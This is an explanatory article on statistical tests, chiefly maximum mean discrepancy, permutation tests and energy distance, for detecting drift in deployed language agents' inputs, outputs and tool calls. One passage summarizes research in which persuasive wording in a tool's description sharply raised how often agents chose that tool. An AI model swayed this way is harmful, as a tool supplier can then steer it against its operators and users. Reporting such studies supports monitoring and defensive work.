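# Maximum mean discrepancy and other distribution tests for detecting drift in deployed language agents

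## What can change in a deployed language agent, and what a test compares

A language agent is a system in which a language model chooses and calls tools, reads their results and continues until a task is complete. A tool is any function that the surrounding program runs at the model's request, such as a database query, a web search or a payment. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners, 86 of whom described systems in production or pilot use. The interviewed teams' agents include one that prepares insurance approvals for clinicians and one that helps engineers sort software incidents. Most such agents have little freedom, with 68% of those in the survey taking at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Fourteen of the 20 interviewed teams use an existing model without further training and steer it through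 written instructions, called the prompt.

A deployed language agent's behaviour can change even when its developers have edited nothing. Drift is a change over time in the probability distribution of an agent's inputs, outputs or tool choices. Distribution tests for drift compare a stored sample of past behaviour (the reference sample) with a recent sample (the current window). One of the main measures used for this comparison is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between the average features of two distributions.

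### The agent log

Both samples come from the agent's log. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for records of what software does, lists the standard fields for language models in *Gen AI*. The five that matter most for drift are the request, the model's output, the name of the tool, the arguments the model passes to the tool, and the tool's result. In the project's own example, a user asks about the weather in Paris. The model calls a tool named get_weather with the argument "Paris", the tool returns "rainy, 57°F", and the model turns this into a sentence for the user. Other fields record the definitions of the available tools, the model the program requested ("gpt-4") and the model that responded ("gpt-4-0613").

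Few logs hold all of this by default. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording the tool's name but makes arguments and results optional. It also advises against capturing instructions, user messages and model outputs unless the operator opts in, because they are often large and sensitive. A team that accepts these defaults can count its tool calls but can't later compare the text of past requests.

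Take an imaginary customer-support agent with four tools. Its calls divided as follows in a past period and in a recent one:

| Tool | Share of calls, reference sample | Share of calls, current window |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge search | 50% | 40% |
| Order lookup | 30% | 30% |
| Email | 15% | 15% |
| Refund | 5% | 15% |

The refund share has tripled, and the knowledge search share has fallen. We can't tell from the shares alone whether chance could produce such a difference, because that depends on the number of calls.

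### Drift in inputs, outputs and tool choices

Input drift is a change in the requests the agent receives, such as more questions about late parcels. Output drift is a change in what the model writes, such as longer answers, more refusals, or a different tone. Tool-choice drift is a change in how often the agent calls each tool, overall or for a given kind of request.

An agent's wording can change substantially while its tool choices change little. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for checking which model a commercial service runs, tested models under system prompts like those a provider adds before the user's request. These prompts often changed the wording of answers enough for text-based tests to reject an unchanged model, but they affected the choice of tool much less.

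*Agent Drift* (2026) proposes a stability index that separately measures which tools an agent selects, the order in which it calls them and the argument values it passes. The support agent could keep making 5% of its calls to the refund tool while the average refund doubled, and a count of tool names would not show the change.

### Causes

The most ordinary cause of drift is a change in users or what they ask for. A delivery strike or a new group of customers changes the mix of requests, and the agent's outputs and tool calls change with it, even though nothing in the system is faulty. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, lists shifting prompts and user populations alongside changes in the model, the document collections, the tools and the rules for refusals. Hostile use is another cause.

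An agent's model can change when its provider points an existing model name at a new version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that found altered behaviour in ChatGPT-5 after two months under one such name. A third-party service may also substitute a cheaper model without notice, and Wang and colleagues set out to detect such substitutions. Pan and colleagues report that even announced upgrades can break prompts and workflows, because these become fitted to one model's habits, and that some teams therefore keep old models running alongside new ones.

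Edits to the prompt and to the program around the model can have unforeseen effects. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes three changes to its coding agent in March and April 2026. On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. On March 26 it released a change with a bug that made the program discard the model's earlier reasoning at every later turn once a session had been idle for over an hour. Users then reported forgetfulness, repetition and "odd tool choices". On April 16 the company added a prompt instruction that capped the text between tool calls at 25 words and most final responses at 100. A wider evaluation later showed a 3% drop for two models.

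Anthropic's engineers had made all three changes themselves, yet they needed more than a week to trace the bug. They found the first complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and their internal evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems. Each change also affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule. The case does not show that a distribution test would have found the problems sooner, since Anthropic does not report running one, and a change confined to a small slice of traffic may barely change the totals.

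Rewording a tool's description can shift an agent's choices even if the tool does the same work as before, because the model selects tools by reading their descriptions. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, took test cases that each paired a user's query with one suitable tool, and added a second tool with an identical interface and an edited description. They ran every case in both orders, 516 cases in all. When the edit added one sentence calling the tool the most effective for the purpose and urging its use whenever possible, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used the edited tool more than seven times as often as the original. Combining several edits raised the ratio to more than eleven. Order also mattered when the two descriptions were identical, with GPT-4.1 correctly using the first tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. These are older models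 and the edits were written to persuade, so the ratios are a poor guide to how a routine rewording would affect a current agent. The results do show that a tool's supplier can change how often an agent uses the tool without changing the agent.

Memory causes the slowest change, at least in agents that keep notes about their users between sessions. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 105 invented professional tasks together with memories of unrelated private habits, such as a dislike of waiting or a taste for the cheapest option. The rate at which task-critical arguments flipped to a worse value, relative to a run with no memory, was 0.38 to 0.83 with these memories and 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral ones. The researchers had refined the tasks to maximize this effect, so the figures describe a worst case. Their term "tool-drift" covers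 changes in arguments but not in the choice of tool, so a log of tool names alone would miss it.

Stored notes can change. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) tracks memories as they are repeatedly rewritten and finds that dates shift and plans end up recorded as facts. Replacing a correct memory with a distorted one raised the failure rate of three models by 84 to 93 percentage points. There is less evidence that changes in memory gradually affect which tool an agent calls. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that learns a clumsy workaround for a simple call and keeps using it, but only as an illustration, without measurements.

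### Why compare distributions

If the correct answers were available, a team could track how often its agent was right. Seldon's *Drift Detection*, the guide to a software library for monitoring machine-learning models, explains that without them, a team has to look for changes in the data instead.

Three quarters of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed evaluate their agents without a benchmark, a set of tasks with expected outputs. Coding agents are easier to check, because a program either compiles and passes its tests or does not. For the insurance agent, feedback arrives late, as a financial loss or a delay in a patient's approval. In the survey, 74% of deployed systems depend on human review. But *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of how practitioners evaluate products built on language models, describes human evaluation as costly and hard to scale, with reviewers who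 disagree about what they are rating.

A log, by contrast, grows with every request and doesn't need to be graded. Counting calls is enough to see that the share of refund calls rose from 5% to 15%, but not to tell whether the extra refunds were mistakes.

### The two-sample question

The reference sample comes from a distribution P, and the current window comes from a distribution Q. The team observes only the two samples, not P or Q themselves. The two-sample question is whether P = Q, and the null hypothesis is that they are equal.

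Two samples from the same distribution usually differ by chance. An agent with a constant refund share of 5% might make 3 refund calls in one sample of 100 calls and 8 in the next 100. A two-sample test reduces the difference between the samples to one number, the test statistic, which tends to be small if P = Q and larger if not. MMD can serve as this statistic. It compares the samples using a kernel, a function that scores how similar two items are.

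The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the observed one if P = Q. A permutation test estimates it by shuffling the labels "reference" and "current". If the p-value falls below a threshold fixed in advance, often 0.05, the test rejects the null hypothesis and reports drift. A p-value of 0.03 means that an unchanged agent would give a difference at least this large in about 3% of such comparisons, not that there is a 3% chance that nothing has changed.

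Two further probabilities describe how good a test is:

- The false-alarm rate is the probability that the test reports drift when the distribution has not changed. For a valid test the threshold sets its limit, so a threshold of 0.05 allows a false alarm in about one unchanged window out of twenty.
- Power is the probability that the test reports drift when a given change has occurred. It has no value until someone names the change: with the same number of calls, a test will have more power against a rise in refunds from 5% to 15% than against a rise from 5% to 6%.

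A stricter threshold lowers both the false alarm rate and the test's power to detect a real change. If a test with little power detects no change, that is almost no evidence that the agent stayed the same, because the test would probably have missed a change anyway.

The test result applies to the window as a whole. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), which concerns attempts to copy a model by sending it many queries, contrasts this with methods that score one input at a time. Each query in such an attack can look plausible, and only the accumulation is unusual. Similarly, each of the support agent's refund calls may look normal even when their overall pattern has changed.

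Textbook versions of these tests assume that records are independent draws, but the records in an agent's logs are not. Xie represents each interaction as a prompt, a response and the feedback that follows, and points out that the feedback shapes later prompts. Tool calls within a task also depend on each other. For example, the result of an order lookup influences whether the agent issues a refund next. Twenty calls from one long conversation therefore usually carry less information about the agent than twenty calls from twenty conversations, and a test that treats the two sets as equally informative can raise too many false alarms.

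### Two factors behind one share

Suppose that each record is one tool call together with the request that led to it. The probability of a given pair is then

P(request, tool) = P(request) × P(tool | request)

The first factor is how common that request is among the records, and the second is how likely the agent is to call that tool given that request. Q splits into the same two factors, and either can change while the other stays the same. Seldon uses the older terms for ordinary prediction models, calling it covariate drift if only the inputs change and concept drift if the relation between input and output changes.

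In the running example, divide the requests into those about refunds and all others. Suppose that in the reference period 20% of calls came from refund requests, and that the agent used the refund tool for 25% of those and for none of the rest. Multiplying gives the 5% share. Here are two ways to reach 15%:

| | Calls that come from refund requests | Refund tool, given a refund request | Refund tool, given another request | Overall refund share |
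|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 20% | 25% | 0% | 5% |
| Only the users change | 60% | 25% | 0% | 15% |
| Only the agent changes | 20% | 35% | 10% | 15% |

If knowledge search makes up the difference within each kind of request, and order lookup and email stay at 30% and 15%, both changes produce the current window's shares of 40%, 30%, 15% and 15%. In the first case, the agent treats each kind of request as it did before. In the second, it has begun to call the refund tool for customers whose requests were about something else. No test on the four shares alone can separate the two cases, however many calls it uses, because the shares are identical. The team can only tell them apart with the requests, which the default log settings leave out.

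## How maximum mean discrepancy is computed and tested

A team comparing whole requests or answers, unlike one comparing refund shares, usually doesn't know which number to look at. The length or topic of the texts may have changed, or some mixture of properties that nobody thought to measure. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, set out MMD as a general method for such comparisons. It takes a very large family of measurements, compares the average of each one between the two samples, and keeps the largest difference.

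### The largest difference in means

Let f be a function that gives every record a number, such as the length of a request in words. If P = Q, the average of f is the same under both distributions, whichever f we pick. The reverse is true as well: if every bounded continuous function has the same average under P and Q, the two distributions are equal. Any drift at all therefore changes the mean of some f. MMD is the largest difference in means over the functions in a chosen class F:

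MMD(P, Q) = max over f in F of [E f(x) − E f(y)]

Here x is a random record from P, y is a random record from Q, and E stands for the expected value.

The class F can't contain every function. Two finite samples of text rarely have a record in common, so some function will almost always equal 1 on every reference record and 0 on every current one. The difference in means would then be 1 whether or not the agent had changed. Gretton and colleagues describe the choice of F as a compromise. F must be rich enough that MMD is zero only if P = Q, but restricted enough that an estimate from samples approaches the true value quickly. They use a kernel to define such a class.

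### Kernels and mean embeddings

The similarity score that a kernel gives two items, k(x, y), behaves as an inner product of their features. If φ(x) is the list of features of x, then k(x, y) multiplies the matching entries of φ(x) and φ(y) and adds up the results. A standard choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here d is the distance between x and y, which for text is the distance between their embeddings. The bandwidth σ sets the scale. Identical items score 1, items one bandwidth apart score 0.61, and items three bandwidths apart score 0.01.

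The mean embedding μ of a distribution is the average of φ(x) over that distribution. For example, if x is a number and φ(x) = (x, x²), the mean embedding consists of the mean of x and the mean of x². A Gaussian kernel corresponds to infinitely many features, but there is no need to compute them because the calculations use only inner products, which the kernel gives directly.

Each function in F is a weighted sum of the features, with weights whose squares add up to at most 1. Mathematicians call F the unit ball of a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. With a Gaussian kernel, this limit on the weights makes the functions smooth, so none can jump from 1 to 0 between two nearly identical records.

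The average of f over P is the same weighted sum applied to the average features, which makes it the inner product of f with μ_P. The difference in means is therefore the inner product of f with μ_P − μ_Q. Since f has length at most 1, this product is largest when f points in the same direction as μ_P − μ_Q, and it then equals the length of that vector:

MMD(P, Q) = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖

Squaring the length and multiplying out gives a formula in kernel values alone:

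MMD²(P, Q) = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

Here x′ and y′ are second, independent draws from P and Q, respectively. The formula adds the average similarity between two reference records to that between two current records, then subtracts twice the average similarity between a reference record and a current one. If P = Q, the three averages are equal and the result is zero.

### Characteristic kernels

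Depending on the kernel, MMD can be zero even when P and Q differ. The simplest kernel for refund amounts, k(x, y) = xy, has the amount itself as its only feature. If an agent used to refund $50 every time and now refunds $10 or $90 equally often, the average refund is unchanged, so this MMD is zero. Adding x² as a second feature would reveal that change, but the MMD would still miss changes that keep both the mean and the variance the same. For example, refunds of $40 or $60, equally often, have a mean of 50 and a variance of 100, and so do refunds that are $50 three quarters of the time, $30 one eighth of the time and $70 one eighth of the time.

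A kernel is characteristic if no two different distributions have the same mean embedding. With such a kernel, MMD is zero only if P = Q. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic for distributions of vectors. For text, this guarantee applies only to the distribution of the text embeddings, so MMD stays at zero if the text changes but its embeddings don't.

Even with a characteristic kernel, MMD can miss a difference between P and Q when the sample is finite. Gretton and colleagues illustrate this by drawing m² records from P and defining Q as the uniform distribution over those records. P and Q differ, but a sample of m records from Q more often than not contains no repeats, and no test can then distinguish it from a sample of m records from P. In *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026) describe MMD as suited to smooth differences between distributions and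 warn that it might miss subtle or localized ones. For an agent, a localized difference could be a new failure on one rare kind of request.

### Two estimators

In practice the team has m reference records, x₁ to xₘ, and n current records, y₁ to yₙ, and it replaces each expected value with an average over pairs. The biased estimator averages over all pairs, including each record paired with itself:

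Biased MMD² = (1/m²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/n²) Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/mn) Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The unbiased estimator omits the self-pairs, so the first two sums below run only over i ≠ j:

Unbiased MMD² = (1/m(m−1)) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/n(n−1)) Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/mn) Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

*Signature Maximum Mean Discrepancy Two-Sample Statistical Tests* (2025) explains that the self-pairs cause the bias. A Gaussian kernel gives each self-pair the maximum value of 1, which raises the two within-sample averages but not the cross-sample average. If P = Q and both samples have m records, the expected value of the biased estimator is (2/m) × [E k(x, x) − E k(x, x′)] instead of zero. For a Gaussian kernel and 100 records in each sample, that is at most 0.02. The bias shrinks as the samples grow, so the estimator is still consistent, meaning it converges to the true value.

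The biased estimate can't be negative, because it is the squared distance between the average features of the two samples. The unbiased estimate leaves out the self-pairs, so it is not a squared distance and can be negative. If P = Q, its expected value is zero, so it must fall below zero for some samples if it varies at all. It is negative when records are, on average, less similar to others in their own sample than to those in the other sample. A negative estimate is not a calculation error, and it gives no evidence of drift.

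### A four-point example

For example, an agent might make 0 and 1 tool calls on two reference requests, and 2 and 3 on two current requests. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, the kernel value for any two requests is exp(−d²/2), where d is the difference between their tool-call counts.

- Within the reference sample, the only pair is 0 and 1. Its distance is 1 and its kernel value is 0.607.
- Within the current window, the only pair is 2 and 3, again with a value of 0.607.
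- Across the samples there are four pairs: 0 and 2 (0.135), 0 and 3 (0.011), 1 and 2 (0.607), and 1 and 3 (0.135). Their mean is 0.222.

The unbiased estimate of MMD² is therefore 0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.222, or about 0.77. Including the self-pairs raises each within-sample average to 0.803, which gives a biased estimate of 1.16.

Gretton and colleagues call the function that produces the largest difference in means the witness function. Its value at any point is proportional to the point's average similarity to the reference sample minus its average similarity to the current window. In the example, these differences are 0.73, 0.43, −0.43 and −0.73 for 0, 1, 2 and 3 calls. After rescaling to length 1, the function's mean is 1.08 higher in the reference sample than in the current window. This equals the square root of the biased estimate, so the two definitions agree.

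The value 0.77 alone doesn't show whether the agent has changed. The same four records give 0.034 with a bandwidth of 10 instead of 1. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) points out that multiplying a kernel by a constant multiplies MMD² by that constant, so a larger value may reflect only a rescaled kernel. A fixed alarm level such as "MMD² above 0.1" therefore has no general meaning.

To judge the value, we can compare it with what the same four records would give if the labels were arbitrary. There are six ways to label two of them "reference" and two "current":

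| Labelled "reference" | Labelled "current" | Unbiased MMD² | Biased MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 2, 3 | 0.769 | 1.162 |
| 2, 3 | 0, 1 | 0.769 | 1.162 |
| 0, 3 | 1, 2 | −0.124 | 0.567 |
| 1, 2 | 0, 3 | −0.124 | 0.567 |
| 0, 2 | 1, 3 | −0.645 | 0.220 |
| 1, 3 | 0, 2 | −0.645 | 0.220 |

The observed split, in the top row, has the largest value, but swapping the two labels gives the same value. Two of the six splits are therefore at least as extreme as the observed one, so p = 2/6, or 0.33, even though the samples don't overlap. With two records in each sample, the test can never raise an alarm at a threshold of 0.05, whatever the records contain. Three records in each allow 20 splits, and the lowest possible p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. Four in each allow 70 splits and a p-value as low as 2/70 = 0.029, so four is the smallest size at which two equal samples can give a p-value below 0.05.

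The two estimators rank the six splits in the same order. This holds for any two samples of equal size, because the sum of all the kernel values is the same however we assign the labels, and both estimators rise when more of that sum lies within the samples. *Signature Maximum Mean Discrepancy Two-Sample Statistical Tests* reports cases in which the biased estimator performed better, but under a permutation test this can happen only if the sample sizes are unequal.

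### The permutation test

With a hundred records in each sample there are far too many splits to list, so a permutation test draws some of them at random:

1. Choose the threshold α and the number of shuffles B before looking at the current window.
2. Pool the m + n records and compute the kernel value for every pair.
3. Compute the statistic T₀ with the true labels.
4. Assign the label "reference" to m records at random and "current" to the other n, then recompute the statistic from the stored kernel values. Do this B times to obtain T₁ to T_B.
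5. Count the shuffles whose statistic is at least as large as T₀, add 1, and divide by B + 1. The result is the p-value.
6. Report drift if the p-value is α or less.

Seldon's *Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, the guide to this detector in the company's monitoring library, describes nearly the same procedure, with the unbiased estimate, a Gaussian kernel by default, and a p-value from shuffling. The software returns both the estimate and the threshold for detecting drift.

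Adding 1 in step 5 counts the true labelling as one of the B + 1 arrangements. If nothing has changed, T₀ is equally likely to take any rank among their statistics, so it has at most a 5% chance of being in the top 5%. This argument holds at any sample size and requires no formula for the distribution of MMD.

With B shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so an alarm at 0.05 requires at least 19 shuffles and an alarm at 0.001 at least 999. More shuffles don't help if the samples are too small. With the four records above, even a million shuffles would give a p-value close to one third.

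Ties lower the false-alarm rate below α. *Cheap Permutation Testing* (Domingo-Enrich, Dwivedi and Mackey, 2025) uses a version of the test that breaks ties at random, which makes the false-alarm rate exactly α. Applied to all six splits of the four records, this version would report drift with a probability of 15%, but an operator has little use for an alarm that depends on a random draw.

#### Exchangeability

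The permutation test requires the records to be exchangeable if P = Q, meaning that reassigning the labels leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Chatalic, Letizia and colleagues (2026) note in *A Scalable Nyström-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* that the false-alarm guarantee needs only exchangeability, which is weaker than independence.

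A permutation test that shuffles single tool calls assumes that the calls are exchangeable. An agent's log can easily break this assumption, because calls from the same conversation depend on each other. Suppose the reference sample consists of five conversations with 20 tool calls each, and the current window of five others. The true labels keep each conversation on one side, but shuffling single calls spreads it across both, which makes the two sides look more alike than two real periods would. The shuffled statistics are then too small, and the test raises too many false alarms. If the conversations are independent of one another, the team can shuffle whole conversations instead. There are 252 ways to assign five of the ten conversations to the reference side, and swapping the two sides doesn't change the statistic, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008.

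The team must also treat the two samples alike when it derives any setting from the data. Gretton and colleagues set the bandwidth to the median distance between the pooled records, which stays the same however the records are shuffled. Seldon lets users compute the bandwidth from the reference sample alone. This saves time at each test but treats the two samples differently, so the exact guarantee no longer applies. The effect is probably small in most cases. Gretton and colleagues found that the median rule and a bandwidth computed on held-out records gave indistinguishable results, and holding records out removes the problem altogether.

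The median is a rule of thumb, and other bandwidths may detect differences it misses. The unbiased estimate goes to zero, even if the samples are far apart, when σ is so small that every record is dissimilar to every other or so large that all records look the same. *A Practical Introduction to Kernel Discrepancies* (Schrab, 2025) also stresses how strongly the bandwidth affects the estimate. However, a team that tries several bandwidths and reports the smallest p-value increases its chance of a false alarm.

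#### Why not a formula?

Many classical tests take their threshold from a known distribution. Gretton and colleagues derive the large-sample distribution of the unbiased estimate when P = Q, but it is an infinite weighted sum of squared normal variables whose weights depend on the unknown P. They also derive a threshold that is valid for every P. With a Gaussian kernel, α = 0.05 and 100 records in each sample, the biased MMD must exceed 0.49, which corresponds to an MMD² of 0.24. An unchanged agent would give an expected MMD² of at most 0.02, so this threshold would miss many real changes, whereas shuffling adapts the threshold to the data.

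### Energy distance

Some monitoring tools and studies report energy distance instead of MMD. It uses distances where MMD uses similarities:

Energy distance = 2 E‖x − y‖ − E‖x − x′‖ − E‖y − y′‖

The expression ‖x − y‖ is the ordinary distance between two vectors. For the four requests, the mean distance between the samples is 2 calls and the distance within each sample is 1 call, so the estimate is 2 × 2 − 1 − 1 = 2.

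Energy distance is a form of MMD. Ni and Huo (2024), in *A Uniform Concentration Inequality for Kernel-Based Two-Sample Statistics*, credit the proof to Sejdinovic and colleagues in 2013. Chatterjee and Ramdas (2025), in *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test*, give the kernel that connects the two:

k(x, y) = ½ (‖x‖ + ‖y‖ − ‖x − y‖)

Substituting this kernel into the formula for MMD² cancels the terms ‖x‖ and ‖y‖ and leaves half the energy distance. In the example, the kernel value is 0 for the pair 0 and 1, 2 for the pair 2 and 3, and 0.5 on average for the four cross pairs. MMD² is therefore 0 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is half the energy distance of 2.

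The kernel is characteristic as long as the vectors have a finite average length, so energy distance too is zero only if P = Q. Energy distance has no bandwidth to choose, which is convenient, but this also means the team can't tune the test to fine or coarse differences. The permutation test works as before, and for the four requests it again gives p = 2/6. If one study uses energy distance and another uses MMD on the same embeddings, they are therefore running the same test with different kernels, and agreement between them is weaker support than agreement between unrelated methods.

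### Computing cost

The number of kernel values grows with the square of the number of records, which is easy to handle for a few hundred records. With 10,000 records in each sample, the full table has 400 million entries and takes up 3.2 gigabytes at eight bytes each. Each shuffle requires summing the whole table again, so 199 shuffles take about 80 billion additions. This matters for a busy agent or a team that repeats the test every hour.

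Gretton and colleagues offered a statistic that needs less computation because it uses each record only once. It groups the records into sets of four, two from each sample, computes an unbiased estimate within each set and averages the results. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of records, and the program can process them as they arrive without storing them. The estimate varies much more than one that uses every pair, because it ignores nearly all of them. It suits a team with plenty of data but limited computing time, since more records can make up for the lost precision.

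Domingo-Enrich and colleagues keep the full statistic but reduce the computation needed for shuffling. Their method divides the pooled records into bins of equal size, adds up the kernel values for each pair of bins, and then shuffles the bins instead of the individual records. With 100 bins, 199 shuffles take about 2 million additions instead of 80 billion. They prove that the test keeps its exact false-alarm rate and that its power stays close to the ordinary test's, even if the number of bins doesn't grow with the sample. The method still computes the kernel for every pair of records once, so its total time is quadratic in the number of records.

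Chatalic and colleagues avoid that first pass with the Nyström method, which approximates a large kernel table from a few of its columns. Their test works as follows:

1. Draw a small number of records, called landmarks, from the pooled data.
2. Describe every record by its kernel values with the landmarks, after a linear transformation that corrects for similarities among the landmarks themselves.
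3. Average these short vectors within each sample and take the distance between the two averages as the statistic.
4. Shuffle the labels and recompute the averages, as in any permutation test.

In one set of experiments, the number of landmarks was the square root of the total number of records. For 20,000 records, that would be 141 landmarks and about 2.8 million kernel values instead of 400 million. The landmarks must be drawn from the pooled data, because drawing them from each sample separately would break the symmetry that the permutation test relies on.

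The experiments covered one synthetic dataset and two sets of simulated particle collisions. In the collision data, 20% or 5% of the events in the second sample came from a new process. The approximation had about the same power as the exact test where the exact test was still feasible. The researchers also prove that, with enough well-chosen landmarks, the smallest MMD the test can reliably detect shrinks with sample size at the best possible rate. The number of landmarks needed depends on the kernel and the data. The collision records had 14 or 8 features, while text embeddings often have hundreds, so a team should check the approximation on its own embeddings before relying on it.

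The martingale test of Chatterjee and Ramdas needs no shuffling. It pairs each reference record with a current one and goes through the pairs in order. For each new pair, the test estimates the witness function from the earlier pairs and measures how far this function separates the two new records. If P = Q, the expected separation is zero whatever the earlier pairs contained, which makes the running sum of the separations a martingale. The average separation, divided by an estimate of its standard deviation, therefore approaches a standard normal distribution as the samples grow. The test reports drift at the 5% threshold if this ratio exceeds 1.645.

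The martingale test still needs the kernel values of all the pairs, so its running time remains quadratic, but it computes the statistic once instead of B + 1 times. In the researchers' simulations, the ordinary permutation test had the most power and the martingale test had slightly less. The martingale test requires samples of equal size, and its result depends on the order of the records. Its false-alarm rate is only approximately right in small samples, whereas a permutation test controls it at any size. In the four-request example, the ratio is 1. With only two pairs, the ratio is always 1 or −1, or undefined if the single comparison is zero, so four records can't produce an alarm with this test either.

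## Comparing prompts and answers

MMD needs a score for how similar two records are, and raw prompts don't come with one. The usual solution is an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents a text, so that texts alike in meaning lie close together. Alibi Detect's *Drift detection on Amazon reviews*, a worked example for Seldon's monitoring library, applies the whole procedure to product reviews:

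1. Cut every review to its first 100 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. Run it through BERT, a language model from 2018, and build the embedding from the model's last eight layers.
3. Compute MMD between 1,000 reference reviews and 1,000 current ones.
4. Shuffle the labels 1,000 times to get a p-value.

In two runs without drift, the p-values were 0.205 and 0.898. When the current sample contained only four-star reviews, both p-values were 0.000 to three decimal places. The ratings may not be the only cause, because the four-star reviews came from the dataset's test split and the reference reviews from its training split.

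Each step restricts what the test can detect. If customers put their request at the end of a long message, cutting the message at 100 tokens removes the request, and the test can't detect changes in it with any kernel. The choice of embedding model also affects the result. *Uncovering Drift in Textual Data* (2023) compares four embedding models by gradually changing the share of one class of text. MMD rose with the size of the change under all four, and soonest under the larger models and those trained to represent whole sentences. However, the scale of MMD depends on the embedding, so a steeper rise doesn't prove that the test has more power. If a team embeds the two samples with different versions of a model, the difference between versions will show up as drift.

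Some teams also shorten the vectors before testing, since kernel tests tend to lose power as the number of dimensions grows. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the texts vary most and drops the others. This removes noise, but also any drift in the dropped directions. For a support agent, the retained directions might distinguish questions about parcels from questions about refunds but not capture a slight change in how customers phrase refund requests.

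### Averages and spread

A simple way to track drift is to average the embeddings in each sample and measure the distance between the two averages. Evidently AI, a company that sells monitoring software, offers this in its open-source library. The squared distance equals MMD² with a linear kernel, the inner product of two embeddings. As in the earlier example of refund amounts, this kernel misses any change that leaves the average the same.

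Suppose one coordinate of the embedding runs from angry to delighted. In the reference sample, half the prompts are at −1 (mildly annoyed) and half at +1 (mildly pleased). In the current window, half are at −3 and half at +3. The average is 0 in both samples, so the linear kernel gives an MMD of 0.

With a Gaussian kernel, MMD² for the same two distributions is 0.93 at a bandwidth of 1 and 0.004 at a bandwidth of 10. When the bandwidth σ is much larger than the distances d between texts, the kernel is close to 1 − d²/(2σ²), so MMD² is approximately the squared distance between the two distributions' averages divided by σ². A Gaussian kernel with too large a bandwidth is therefore nearly as poor as a linear kernel at detecting changes that leave the average the same.

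The MMD formula combines three average similarities. At bandwidth 10, these are 0.990 within the reference sample, 0.918 within the more scattered current window, and 0.952 between the two. The formula adds the two within-sample averages and subtracts twice the cross-sample average. Because the cross-sample average is almost halfway between the other two, the result is close to zero even though the samples differ in spread.

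Song and Chen (2021), in *A Fast and Effective Large-Scale Two-Sample Test Based on Kernels*, therefore add a second statistic that compares the two within-sample averages directly. In the example, these averages differ by 0.072, about 16 times the MMD². When Song and Chen simulated normally distributed data in which the variance of one coordinate doubled, their test had more power than a version of MMD that averages over blocks of records, even though they had tuned the bandwidth only for the MMD test. When the mean changed instead, the two tests performed similarly.

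### The median heuristic

The median heuristic, the usual rule for choosing the bandwidth, sets it to the median distance between the pooled records. Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017), in *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic*, call the rule a safe choice in many circumstances but note that there is little theory explaining why.

In d dimensions, the distance between two random records and the median of such distances both grow roughly with √d. *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing under Mean-difference Alternatives* (2014) shows that any bandwidth of at least this order gives about the same power, while smaller ones usually do worse. This gives some support for using the median distance as the bandwidth for long vectors, but the result only covers a shift in the mean, which even a linear kernel can detect.

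Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2023) point out in *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* that the median heuristic works badly if the drift happens at a very different scale from the median distance. For example, suppose a support agent receives requests on ten equally common topics. Requests on different topics are 10 units apart, and each topic has two common phrasings, 1 unit apart. Since 90% of pairs are from different topics, the median distance is 10, and the heuristic sets the bandwidth to 10. If customers then switch from one phrasing to the other, the kernel values hardly change, because the two phrasings have a similarity of 0.995, against 1 for identical requests. Chance differences in the mix of topics have a much larger effect, because the similarity of two requests is 0.61 if their topics differ and about 1 if they match. At bandwidth 1, the similarity of the two phrasings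 drops to 0.61, which makes the switch much easier to detect.

### Learned and combined kernels

One remedy is to learn the kernel from data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, use

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] q(x, y)

Here φ is a neural network that turns a record into features, κ is a Gaussian kernel on those features, and q is a Gaussian kernel on the original records. The small constant ε ensures that q always contributes, even if the network gives two different records the same features.

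An ordinary Gaussian kernel depends only on the distance between two records, so it treats every region alike. Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two distributions that each have nine clusters. The cluster centres are the same in both, but the shapes differ in a different way for each cluster, so no single bandwidth suits all nine. A learned kernel can adapt to each cluster, and it had more power in their experiment.

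To train the network, Liu and colleagues maximize the ratio of the estimated MMD² to its standard deviation, which approximately maximizes the test's power in large samples. Maximizing MMD² alone would not work, because just rescaling the kernel could raise it. They train on one part of the data and run the permutation test on the other. If both used the same records, the network could fit chance differences between the samples, and a valid permutation test would have to retrain it after every shuffle.

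Chatterjee and Bhattacharya warn that the split reduces power when the window is small. With 200 prompts in each sample, for example, an even split leaves 100 in each for the test. Liu and colleagues report clear gains over simple kernels on synthetic data, particle-physics records and images. The gain on text embeddings might be smaller, because an embedding model already extracts many of the features that φ would learn.

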